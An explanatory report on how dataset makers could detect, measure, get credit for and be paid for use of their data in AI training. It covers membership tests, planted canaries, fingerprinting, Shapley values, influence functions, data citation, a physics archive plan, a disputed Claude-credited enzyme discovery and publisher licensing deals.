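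Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace that training documents leave in OLMo 2, a language model with about a billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. The Allen Institute had published the data and the training recipe, so the team could repeat one 50-billion-token stage of the training and change only a few documents. The team assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from the preprint site arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The documents in each pair were similar in source, length and difficulty, and the team flipped a coin to choose which one went into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the Allen Institute's own, which had trained on the same data apart from the replaced documents.

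The team concentrated on 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared only once. Training left a trace in 85% of them, where the inserted document's probability under the model rose more than its partner's. But documents varied so much that this rarely identified any single one. A test set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents caught only 3.8% of the used ones, and a refined version caught 8.8%. Tests without a comparison model did barely better than guessing.

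The test caught 6% of arXiv papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four appearances and 79% at eight, although the figures for repeated papers are based on only about 100 pairs at each level. A dataset that many people have reposted should therefore be easier to detect, but harder to trace back to its original host.

### Testing a whole dataset

A host usually wants to know whether a company used its database. Many entries give much stronger evidence of this than one, because chance variation between documents averages out while the small effect of training remains. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues' test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The later training that turns a language model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect.

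An outsider would do worse, because the team had an almost perfect comparison model. If the team had used an earlier public version of OLMo 2 instead, the same test would have needed 87 pairs.

The choice of unused documents for comparison matters even more. Training on some arXiv papers made the model better at predicting other arXiv papers it had never seen, and this gain was nearly twice the effect of including a particular paper in the training data. When the team compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. Testing more papers would not fix this error, because it affects all of them.

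The enzyme institute would face the same problem. A model trained only on a rival database would get better at predicting the institute's entries too. To avoid a false accusation, the institute would need entries that were not used in training and otherwise resemble its own, but it has published all of its entries.

### How far to trust a positive result

Even a good test can mislead if few models used the database. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 enzyme models used it, and the test flags 60 of those 100. The number of the other 900 that it wrongly flags depends on its false alarm rate.

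| Out of 1,000 models | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Models that used the database and get flagged | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Models that did not use it but get flagged | 9 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Chance that a flagged model used the database | 60 ÷ 69 = 87% | 60 ÷ 150 = 40% |

If *p* is the share of models that used the data, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that a positive result is correct is *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the 3.8% detection rate from the OLMo experiment, a 1% false alarm rate and one model in ten having used the data, that probability is only about 30%. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if only one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms.

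Proving that a model was trained on a dataset requires a test with a known false alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can establish this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require the same model trained without the data, and no such model exists for a company's product. Testers often substitute documents published after the model's training, but newer documents differ in other ways, so the developer can always attribute the result to those differences.

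The argument is strong for data that are already public. Banaei and colleagues could measure their false alarms only because they had chosen the inserted documents at random and the Allen Institute had released a suitable comparison model. A host can also make a random choice, but only before releasing the data.

### Marks planted in advance

Suppose the institute writes 1,000 invented sentences, picks one at random, adds it to a curator's comment and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it checks which of the 1,000 a company's model assigns the highest probability. If the model has never seen any of them, the published sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, so the institute knows its false alarm rate without needing a second model for comparison. Researchers call such marks canaries or copyright traps. They also use watermarks, which spread a hidden pattern across many documents.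 The telephone company Rural used the same idea when it planted four fictitious listings and caught Feist copying them.

A scientific database can't safely plant false entries, as Rural did. A researcher might choose an enzyme because of a false speed, and other databases might copy the value long before the institute caught anyone. If the institute warned users that a few entries were false, they would have reason to doubt all the others. An invented sentence in a comment would do less harm, but builders of specialist models usually drop the comments. A faint pattern in the last decimal place might disappear when a developer averages repeated measurements.

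The institute could instead use a coin flip, as the OLMo experiment did, publishing a random half of its new entries immediately and the rest a year later. It could then test whether a model trained in the meantime fits the early half better. Every published value would be genuine, though users would wait longer for some of them. The comparison would fail if the company had also extracted the delayed values from the source papers, so this method suits unpublished measurements best. The OLMo experiment used text, so it is unknown how many enzyme entries the institute would need.

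### Fingerprints in fine-tuned models

Planted marks don't help with data that have already been released. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a dataset's natural style in a model's answers. They fine-tuned three open models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights, on medical questions and answers from two sources and on court judgments from Delaware. They paired each dataset with a decoy from the same field, such as judgments from Arizona, that a dishonest developer might claim to have used.

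Their test needs only the model's answers. A program sends the model almost empty prompts, so that the wording does not steer the replies, and turns some of the replies into new prompts. It collects 2,000 replies and compares their meaning and characteristic vocabulary with those of 2,000 entries from the owner's dataset. The comparison produces a score between 0 and 1, and a score reliably above 0.5 counts as evidence that the model was trained on the dataset.

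The team also played the part of a developer trying to avoid detection, using three tactics:

- training on a different part of the dataset from the part the owner used for the comparison;
- having a program paraphrase the data before training;
- training one model on the data and then a second model to imitate the first one's answers to questions from the decoy.

Averaged over a range of thresholds, the test detected 95.6% of the models that had used the data and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the others. It also worked on gpt-4.1-nano, a commercial OpenAI model that the team had fine-tuned on 3,000 medical entries. A standard membership test wrongly identified the decoy as the training data, because text written by ChatGPT is easier to predict than real conversations between patients and doctors.

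These rates are probably optimistic, because the team chose its thresholds using the same datasets it tested them on. There were also few decoys, and one came close to the limit. Even if the rates held up, about 71% of positive results would be correct when one model in ten had used the data.

The test identifies a style, which several datasets can share. It is meant to catch a developer who trained on a different part of the owner's data, so it can't tell one release of a database from another. A table of reaction speeds also has very little style to identify, unlike a curator's comments. Huang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, in which a single dataset has a large effect on the model. A few thousand comments among trillions of training tokens would be much harder to find.

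The method also creates a privacy risk, since prompts that reveal a dataset's style can reveal personal details too. For controlled medical data, a host would have to weigh that risk before letting outsiders run such tests.

### Facts with many sources

The value 14 could reach a model through the source paper, the institute's database, a merged dataset or the student's file on Hugging Face. A good model should also predict a value close to 14 without having seen any of them. A correct prediction is therefore weaker evidence of where the model learned the value when the dataset is more accurate.

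Tests also often flag records that merely resemble the training data, as Rezaei and Liu showed in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). They imagined an auditor presenting such a test to a judge, and the accused company discrediting it by showing that it also flags similar records the company never used. Enzyme databases contain many similar records because laboratories often measure dozens of slightly mutated versions of the same enzyme.

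Mistakes in a dataset are better evidence that a model learned from it than correct values are. Suppose the institute once recorded 140 for the enzyme and corrected it to 14 in the next release. A model that predicts about 140 for this enzyme, but gets its close relatives right, probably learned from the old release, either directly or through somebody else's copy. One such case could be a coincidence, but a few dozen would be hard to explain any other way. Every long-running database has a history of corrections, so the institute could run this test without adding any new errors.

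### Measuring how much a dataset mattered

If the institute knows that a company used its database, it may want a contribution estimate. The most direct method is leave-one-out, which means training the model again without the dataset and comparing the results:

leave-one-out value of A = score with all the data − score without A

Suppose database A raises a model's score from 0 to 60 points. Database B duplicates A, so it also adds 60 points on its own but nothing once the model has A. Database C covers different enzymes and always adds 20. The model trained on all three scores 80.

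Removing either dataset A or dataset B alone doesn't change the score, because both contain the same data. Removing C lowers the score by 20 points. Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B no credit, although together they account for 60 of the 80 points.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the developer could add the datasets:

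Shapley value of *i* = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of datasets, *v* is the score of a model trained on a given group, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Three datasets have six possible orders. A adds 60 points in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other three, so its average is 30. B also averages 30, and C adds 20 in every order.

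| | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B (duplicate of A) | 0 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

The Shapley values add up to the full score, which makes them attractive for dividing payments, but using them this way rewards copying. If someone uploads a third copy of A, each of the three gets 20 points. A's makers drop from 30 points to 20, while the two copiers get 40 between them. A developer whose records show that B is a copy could avoid this by treating A and B as one dataset.

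Both measures also depend on how the developer scores the model. A database of bacterial enzymes might be worth 60 points if the test concerns bacteria and almost nothing if it concerns human drugs. The institute and the company could therefore disagree about the database's contribution even if they trained the same models.

Computing exact Shapley values requires a separate model for every possible combination of datasets, or 2ⁿ − 1 models for n datasets. That is 7 models for three datasets and over a million for 20. If each of the 50,000 entries in the enzyme database were treated as a dataset, the number of models would have more than 15,000 digits.

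Shortcuts reduce the work. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes one that adds data in random orders and stops when the score hardly changes. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) needs only one model for each source and calculates what combinations of sources would have produced, but it applies to one late stage of chatbot training. *Local Shapley* (2026) considers only the training data relevant to a given prediction.

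### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out a single entry without training another model. The usual formula, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give it, compares a training entry with a query, such as a request to predict one enzyme's speed:

influence = (gradient for the query) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the entry)

A gradient lists how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, which the training program uses to correct the weights. The Hessian, H, describes how the total error curves around the final weights. It matters because an entry can move a weight further when the other data constrain that weight less. A high positive score means that without the entry the model would probably make a larger error on the query.

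In a model with a single weight, if the gradients are 2 for the query and 3 for the entry, and the curvature H is 6, the influence is 2 × 3 ÷ 6 = 1. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would be a table with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, which no computer can store. Every practical method therefore approximates H, and the methods differ mainly in how they do so.

The formula also assumes that training continued until the error was as low as possible, but developers of large models usually stop earlier. It approximates leave-one-out, so it can also give two duplicates too little weight, because removing one has little effect while the other remains.

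### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers check these estimates by removing some of the data, retraining the model and comparing the actual change with the predicted one. They usually report a correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tests how well different methods predict the change in a model's outputs when random 1% portions of its training data are removed. For an image classifier, the best older methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.25 with the actual changes. For Gemma-2B, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned, they did no better than guessing. The paper's own method, which works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate the influence exactly, reached 0.96 and 0.97 respectively. It becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because it assumes that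 effects add up. This could be a problem for measuring the influence of a whole database, which may be a large part of a specialist model's training data.

Faster methods are much less accurate. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) removed 50 examples from a small training set, one at a time, and repeated each comparison 50 times to average out random variation. Their estimates correlated with the true effects of removal at 0.40, slightly better than 0.36 for the method they built on. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the training data.

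Facts are especially hard to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one language model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that linked selected pairs of names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The second model did not know 261 facts that the first one knew. They used three influence methods to look for the sentences that had taught the first model those facts. On average, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences linked the two names. On another collection of text, the highest figure was 35%. Many of the other sentences mentioned only one of the names, and these may also have helped the model. The methods did better with grammar, scoring up to 86% on one sentence pattern.

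Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation or misplaced blame. They tested small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

Repetition in training data makes it easier to detect that a developer used a document, but harder to measure that document's influence. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so that only their own documents could be the source. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but less than 10% when 50 documents did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Plain keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts had distinctive names.

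The team traced much of the failure to averaging scores over a whole document when only a few words stated the fact. Counting only the most influential words, and changing how the methods treat words the model already predicts confidently, raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Better methods may therefore come soon, but widely repeated scientific facts are still hard to trace with current ones.

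### What the estimates cost and who can run them

The exact method in *MAGIC* takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must repeat the calculation for each prediction someone wants to explain. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by covering many predictions with fewer calculations, but they tested this on a language model with only 92 million weights.

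Even the methods that need less computation take a lot of time or storage. Li and colleagues report that EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer 487 queries on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. Their own method stores a compressed gradient for each training example for reuse. It answered the same queries in under five minutes, but needed about 550 gigabytes of storage to come close to EK-FAC's accuracy.

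Li and colleagues also applied their method to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The most accurate version took up about 1.4 terabytes. At that rate, a billion documents would need nearly 400 terabytes, and the developer would first have to run them all through the model again. They have not tested the method on the full training data of a large model.

A wealthy developer could probably afford this, but the institute couldn't do it without the training data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) call the problem still largely unsolved in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* and note that commercial services don't disclose what their models were trained on.

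| Method | What it needs | Who could run it on a commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test with a comparison model | The probabilities the model assigns, and a similar model trained without the data | The developer; outsiders only if both are available |
| Planted marks | Marks added before release, and usually the model's probabilities | The host, if the company gives access to the probabilities |
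| Fingerprint of a fine-tuned model | The model's answers and a sample of the dataset | Anyone who can use the model |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | The developer |
| Leave-one-out and Shapley values | The training data, the recipe and enough computing power | The developer |

Specialist models are a much easier case. A group that trains an enzyme model on three databases can calculate exact Shapley values for them by training seven models. Chance affects each training run, so the group might train every model five times and average the scores, for 35 runs in total. Many university groups should be able to do this, and it would avoid the approximations that make influence functions unreliable.

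### What would persuade a court, a journal or a funder

A membership test doesn't directly show whether a company copied protected material, which is what a court has to decide. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that such tests are poor evidence against image generators, because owners have to show that the generated pictures resemble their own and the tests only produce a yes or a no. That argument goes too far for claims about the training copies themselves. In the Ross case, the court compared the wording of the training questions with Westlaw's headnotes and never needed a matching output. Under the EU database right, though, even with a positive test the institute would have to show that the company took a substantial part of the database, and evidence that it trained on some entries can't establish how many it used.

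The institute should therefore use a positive result mainly to persuade a judge to order the company to hand over its training records. If the company has deleted them, the test may be the main evidence left, and the company will attack its false alarm rate. Showing that the model reproduces dozens of the database's old errors, or that it fits a randomly chosen half of the entries better than the other half, would be much harder to challenge on those grounds than a standard membership score. An independent expert should also run the same test on models that were certainly not trained on the database.

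Journals can ask authors which data they used to train a model. An editor who receives a paper about a new enzyme model can require a list of its training databases and the model's score when trained without each one. A membership test might prompt the editor to question an incomplete list, but a positive result that is 40% or even 87% reliable is too weak to justify accusing anyone of misconduct.

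A funder that wants to know how widely a database is used can accept more errors, because it doesn't need to identify any particular model. For example, if the test detects 60% of the models trained on the database and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and it flags 69 models out of 1,000, the funder can estimate that 100 were trained on the database. The funder needs both rates to do this, so it would first have to try the test on open models whose training data are public.

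A funder also has to choose the right measure when deciding how to spend its money. Leave-one-out correctly predicts that the model would lose nothing if database A closed, and it predicts the same for database B. But the model would lose 60 of its 80 points if both closed, so the funder should also estimate the effect of closing them together.

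## How can the makers of a dataset be credited?

Naming the makers of a dataset is much easier than measuring how much their data contributed to a model. A developer can cite a database when it releases a model, and a chatbot can link to a page it looked up. But when an answer comes from a model's weights, current systems cannot identify whose data shaped it. Scientists also have not agreed on what fair credit would be when a model trains on thousands of datasets.

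### How researchers cite data now

*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) distinguishes three functions of a citation: letting readers check a claim, crediting the people behind the source, and recording where the information came from. A reference to a paper usually does all three, but data need more preparation before a citation can do the same.

The basic tool is a persistent identifier, usually a DOI (digital object identifier), which still leads to the same dataset if the host moves its files. DataCite, a non-profit organisation, registers DOIs for datasets along with their creators, titles and versions. In 2014 FORCE11, a group of researchers, librarians and publishers, issued principles that treat data as a research output in its own right. Under these principles, people and software should be able to read a data citation and find the exact data it refers to.

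This is difficult when the database keeps changing. Suppose a researcher searches the enzyme database for bacterial enzymes measured at 37°C and gets 3,120 entries, one of which the institute later corrects from 140 to 14. A reference to the whole database would not show readers which entries she used or what values they contained at the time. The Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing, recommends that hosts keep every old value with its date. It also recommends that they store the search, the time it ran and a checksum of the result, and give the stored search its own identifier. A reader could then rerun the search on the database as it stood that day, get the same 3,120 entries, including the uncorrected 140, and use the checksum to confirm that they match the original result.

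Readers can now check the work, but the credit still goes to the database as a whole. Silvello and others have developed methods for dividing it among the entries a search returned and their sources. Under a simple rule, if a search returned three entries from one laboratory and one from another, the laboratories would get 0.75 and 0.25 of the citation. Transitive credit would pass some of this further back, so if the first laboratory owed a fifth of its result to the group that supplied its bacteria, that group would get 0.15 of the citation.

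These methods work only for databases that record where each entry came from, and somebody still has to choose how to divide the credit. An equal split gives a year's work on one difficult enzyme the same credit as an afternoon's routine test.

Even ordinary data citation is far from universal. Many researchers mention a dataset in the text of a paper instead of listing it among the references, so citation indexes miss it, and it is hard to calculate how often reused data go uncited. Some datasets also have few citations because few people use them. Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery*, found that 87% of the datasets on Zenodo, a general-purpose repository, had fewer than 100 downloads in 2024. Bots may account for some of those downloads.

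### Why training breaks the citation

A trained model's weights do not record its sources, so its training data are "lost to citation", as Silvello puts it. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, think this could damage the incentives for research. Scientists have never cited every source of their ideas, but they could usually trace an idea back if they tried, whereas someone who gets an idea from a chatbot may be unable to. Castellacci and colleagues argue that if original work earns less recognition, researchers will do less of it and spend more time recombining existing work. They base this prediction on economic theory and do not measure the effect. It is plausible for a data host that uses citations to justify its next grant, but less so for dataset makers who were already getting almost no citations.

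To cite data properly, a language model would need to cite the right amount of it. A reference to a whole database names no laboratory. In Silvello's example, citing Wikidata, a large public collection of facts, for the fact that aspirin treats headaches would lump that fact together with millions of unrelated ones. But a single fact has no author or title, and the people who deserve credit for it depend on its history. An experimenter measured the enzyme value 14, for example, a curator checked it, and a model builder may have averaged it with two other laboratories' results. A citation can name these people only if someone recorded each step.

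The timing of the citation also matters, because the information available when a developer releases a model differs from what is available when the model answers a question.

| Moment | What could be cited | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | Each training dataset and its version | The developer may not know or disclose the original source |
| Answer based on retrieval | The page, the database entries or the search that returned them | Incomplete metadata, and no support for citing the exact entries |
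| Answer from the weights | The training data that shaped the answer, each with its share | Contribution estimates are expensive and approximate, and need the training data |

Silvello considers the last of these realistic only for open models with documented training data. Even then, a contribution estimate gives a number for a training example, and someone would still have to link that example to the creator, title and version that a citation must name.

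Silvello recommends starting with retrieval, because the source is available when the model writes its answer. To do this well, the software would have to record which database entries each part of the answer came from, and researchers would need tests for data citations like those they now use for document citations. Silvello also suspects that models are bad at citing data partly because their training text contains few good examples. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, scientists' poor citation habits would pass to chatbots and then back to the scientists who copy from them.

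### The physicists' plan for a shared archive

One group of physicists has discussed in detail how to credit people whose data train a model. They use angle-resolved photoemission spectroscopy (ARPES), which shines light on a material and measures the energy and direction of the electrons that the light knocks out. The results show how electrons behave inside the material and help explain, for example, why some materials become superconductors. Laboratories have collected ARPES data for more than four decades, but much of it stays on their own computers. In *Framework for an AI-Ready ARPES Community Database*, Shen, Wong and colleagues (2026) propose a shared archive that could eventually be used to train large AI models.

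The plan came out of a meeting at Stanford University on 4–6 August 2026. The organisers asked all 23 invited speakers in advance what would make them want to deposit their data. On the second day, participants posted 187 anonymous cards on an online board, and 48 voters cast 617 votes for the ones that mattered most to them. The organisers merged similar cards and added up their votes, so a total could count the same person more than once. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the votes as a sign of what concerned a self-selected group and do not claim they represent the whole field.

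Credit for reuse was the most popular condition for depositing data, with 17 votes across four cards. One was for a citation whenever a publication reuses data, except for training on the whole archive. The others were for credit to the students and postdocs who took the measurements, credit to the people who grew the samples, and an acknowledgement in the main text of papers.

Credit also produced the longest discussion on the board, in which participants came to treat reuse in a paper and training on the whole archive as different problems. If a paper reuses a few datasets, the archive can give each one a DOI and require the authors to cite it. If a developer trains on everything, no single dataset matters much, and Shen and colleagues want a separate form of credit. They list four options:

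- a citation of the archive as a whole;
- a manifest, which is a file that names every dataset used to train a released model;
- statistics that show depositors how often others use their data;
- contribution estimates, as an experiment.

One lecturer at the meeting hoped that contribution estimates would stop scientists' data from disappearing "into a black box". Shen and colleagues are more cautious. Because nobody has validated these estimates as measures of scholarly contribution, they would use them only alongside manifests and contributor records. They consider the whole question unresolved, and their pilot archives are meant to test whether depositors would accept a manifest and usage statistics as adequate credit.

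A manifest has an advantage over a citation of the whole archive because it can be used to identify individual contributors. The draft rules require every dataset to name the people who measured the data and grew the sample, so software could use the manifest to find them all. DeepMind thanked the Protein Data Bank without naming its depositors, who were too numerous to list in a paper but could have been listed in a file.

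However, the credit might not be worth much if everyone in the archive got the same amount. If indexes counted each trained model as a citation of every dataset in its manifest, careless measurements would get as much credit as careful ones, and depositors could gain by splitting their data into many small sets. It would be better for indexes to show the number of models trained on a dataset separately from its citation count.

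### Who should be named

The meeting did not settle who should get credit for a dataset. An ARPES measurement may depend on the student who ran the experiment, the head of the laboratory, the person who grew the crystal and the staff of the facility that supplied the light. One proposal would credit facilities for their infrastructure but not for interpreting the results. Another would adopt a shared credit policy like those of the big particle physics collaborations, whose papers can have thousands of authors. That would include everyone, but being on such a long list might not help a student get a job.

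Participants also asked whether students should get a citation or a line on their CV, how citation indexes would pick up deposited data, and whether being "first" means being first to measure an effect, upload the data, publish them or have the idea. One suggestion was that the date of deposit would show who measured first, while credit for an interpretation would still go to whoever first published it or posted a preprint.

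Some proposals went beyond names and citations. One speaker wanted facilities to consider a group's work on sharing data when they allocate time on their equipment. Laboratories compete for that time, so this might be a stronger incentive to share data than a citation.

A proposal to require the depositor's permission for each use received four votes. Most of the comments were against it, because nobody could train a model on a whole archive if thousands of people had to agree first. Some commenters still wanted the archive to notify depositors, so that depositors would at least know who was using their work.

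Depositors can also get credit without releasing their data. One project at the meeting is training a model on ARPES data from 102 compounds. The project lets laboratories contribute data for training only, and publishes only a description of their measurements. A manifest could therefore name a laboratory whose data remained private.

### Naming datasets when a model is released

Creative Commons' March 2026 brief *Attribution & AI Outputs* agrees that developers who train on a defined dataset can cite it. For text collected from the web, they could list the sites or addresses, but this would often leave individual authors unnamed, and hardly anyone except other developers would find a list of millions of links useful.

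A scientific database is easier to credit. A developer who downloads release 12 of the enzyme database can cite that release in one line, and readers could then use the institute's records to find the laboratories behind each entry.

Only 7.1% of the models in the February 2026 audit listed a training dataset. A CC BY licence usually doesn't require developers to list one, because its attribution condition applies only when they share the material. Creative Commons thinks social norms and policy are also needed. Academics cite their sources out of courtesy, to protect their reputations and because their institutions expect it, even where no law requires it. Creative Commons also warns in the brief that impractical rules would discourage legitimate reuse.

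Norms have not worked well for another kind of disclosure, authors' use of AI. Major publishers began requiring authors to declare it in 2023, but only 1.5% of medical manuscripts include a declaration, according to research that Castellacci and colleagues cite. Readers think less of a paper if they know that AI helped to write it, so authors have a reason not to disclose it. Naming a respected database carries no such penalty, but companies that fear lawsuits or want to hide their methods from competitors still have a reason not to name one.

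If journals required a manifest, companies that want to publish in them, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, might provide one, but the requirement would not affect a chatbot developer that never submits a paper.

### Showing sources next to an answer

Creative Commons suggests that an answer could also include the names of the model and, where known, its training datasets. A specialist model could easily print "trained on release 12 of the enzyme database" beside each prediction. But a chatbot would have to attach the same enormous list to every answer, whatever the question.

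A chatbot that searches the web can give a more specific reference, but the source it links to may not be the one that shaped its answer. Suppose it learned the value 14 in training. When a user asks about the enzyme, it finds the institute's page and answers 14 with a link, though it might have given the same number without the page. A tester could check this by changing the fetched text to 41. If the chatbot still answered 14, the number must have come from somewhere else, probably its weights.

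Silvello cites work by Wallat and colleagues showing that models often attribute claims to documents that don't support them or that the models didn't rely on. Silvello also cites Ding and colleagues, who found that people trust answers with citations too readily, even when the citations are random.

The link is useful for checking the number, as long as the page supports it. It is less reliable as credit, because the program may have fetched someone else's copy. In the example, if the chatbot originally learned the number from the institute's database, the institute gets the credit it deserves, but only by luck.

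Creative Commons points to OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches a model's public training data for passages that match the model's answer word for word. It could find a curator's distinctive sentence, but a match for the number 14 would not help users identify where the number came from. Even a long match shows only that the passage was in the training data, not that it caused the answer.

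Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million published biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. The likely reason is that authors copy references from chatbots without checking them. The audit did not examine dataset references separately, but fabricated ones would be at least as hard to spot, because fewer readers follow those links.

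### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

Credit is hardest to settle when the data have never been published. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system whose DNA contains repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) attributes the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 agents searched a huge DNA database and that nobody yet knows what the system does.

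Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had already found the enzyme system announced as Claude's discovery. According to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, he had worked on the system for four years, and his team had often used Claude and given it important findings. He suspected that the discovery had drawn on his work, the report adds.

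Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had done more to guide the search than Anthropic had suggested.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to a New York Times story that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

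Several explanations fit these facts. The agents may have found the system independently, which is plausible if both groups were searching much the same DNA data for unusual patterns. Anthropic's scientists may have pointed the agents towards a promising family of enzymes, perhaps after hearing about it from colleagues in the field. Or information from the Copenhagen team's conversations may have reached the project in a way that Anthropic's reply doesn't cover or that the company doesn't know about.

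Mestre could use dated drafts to show that his team had the result first, but the drafts would not show how the agents found it. Anthropic has the evidence that could settle this, such as the instructions to the agents, the logs of their search and the training data. The company's account may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

Testing the model would probably not settle the matter either. The drafts were unpublished, so if Claude could complete distinctive sentences from them, that would be strong evidence that it had trained on them. But a failure to complete them would prove little, because membership tests miss most documents that appear only once in the training data. A hint that a scientist typed into the agents' instructions would leave no trace in the weights.

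Another possible route involves no training on transcripts. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises a report by Tom Howarth in *Science* on what AI companies could learn by analysing many conversations together. They might see which problems attract attention or where researchers seem close to a breakthrough. In a small field, a few people who kept asking about an unusual enzyme would stand out. Howarth presents this as a possibility, without evidence that it happened here. Rules against training on conversations don't necessarily forbid such analysis.

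Howarth describes a similar case in mathematics. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether his and Levent Alpöge's extensive work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could have contributed. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that their recent activity could not have influenced the model or the result. Neither Buckmaster nor Mestre claims proof that a company used their work. Each company investigated or answered the question itself, and an independent auditor with access to the logs and training records would be more convincing.

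Scientists can get credit for their own work without proving that anyone copied it, since two groups can share recognition for the same discovery. But others can cite the Copenhagen team only if there is something public to cite. The ARPES physicists' plan may partly solve this. It includes a private area where a group could store data before publication and release them later, an idea that got 10 votes on the board. If the archive recorded the date of each deposit, a group could later show when it had the data without revealing them early. Research POP also advises scientists to keep their own records of how they used AI, outside the company's platform, and to consider running an open model on their own computers for their most sensitive work.

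## How could the makers of a dataset be paid?

The most reliable way to earn money from a scientific dataset is to control access to the files and sell a licence, as several chemical databases do. There seems to be no working scheme that pays the makers of already public data when companies train on it. If one existed, paying the repository would make more sense than paying individual scientists, because each person's share would be tiny.

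### Selling a licence directly

Academic publishers have made the best-known deals with AI companies. Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in May 2024 that Microsoft would pay it an initial $10 million for access to its content, with further payments over three years. Informa later put its total from AI deals in 2024 at more than $75 million. The publisher Wiley earned $23 million from AI licensing in the financial year that ended in April 2024 and $40 million in the next one.

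Authors received much less. Taylor & Francis told them it would pay royalties according to their contracts, but many complained that nobody had asked them and that they could not opt out. Johns Hopkins University Press let authors opt out and told those who stayed in to expect less than $100 per title for each licence. These royalties are for books. Scientists rarely earn royalties on journal articles, so a laboratory that reported an enzyme's speed in a journal would normally get nothing from the publisher's deal.

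The publishers' deals are based on copyright in the text, and that copyright doesn't cover the measurements. An AI company also pays for complete, clean files and for protection against lawsuits. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books is a poor guide to the price of a training licence.

Owners of scientific databases sell licences too, but seldom publish prices. Elsevier sells access to Reaxys, a database of chemical reactions. In 2018 Marwin Segler and colleagues trained a model to plan how to make new molecules, using about 12 million of its reactions. DrugBank, a Canadian database of medicines, is free for many academic uses but charges companies. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, a British charity, holds more than a million crystal structures of small molecules. Anyone can look up a single structure for free, but using the whole collection requires a licence.

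The licence fees go to the owner of the database. At the Cambridge centre they help to pay the curators, who are among the dataset's makers. The chemists who deposited the structures get a well-kept archive but no fee. These licences work because the owner can refuse to hand over the full file, whether or not it has a legal right in the data.

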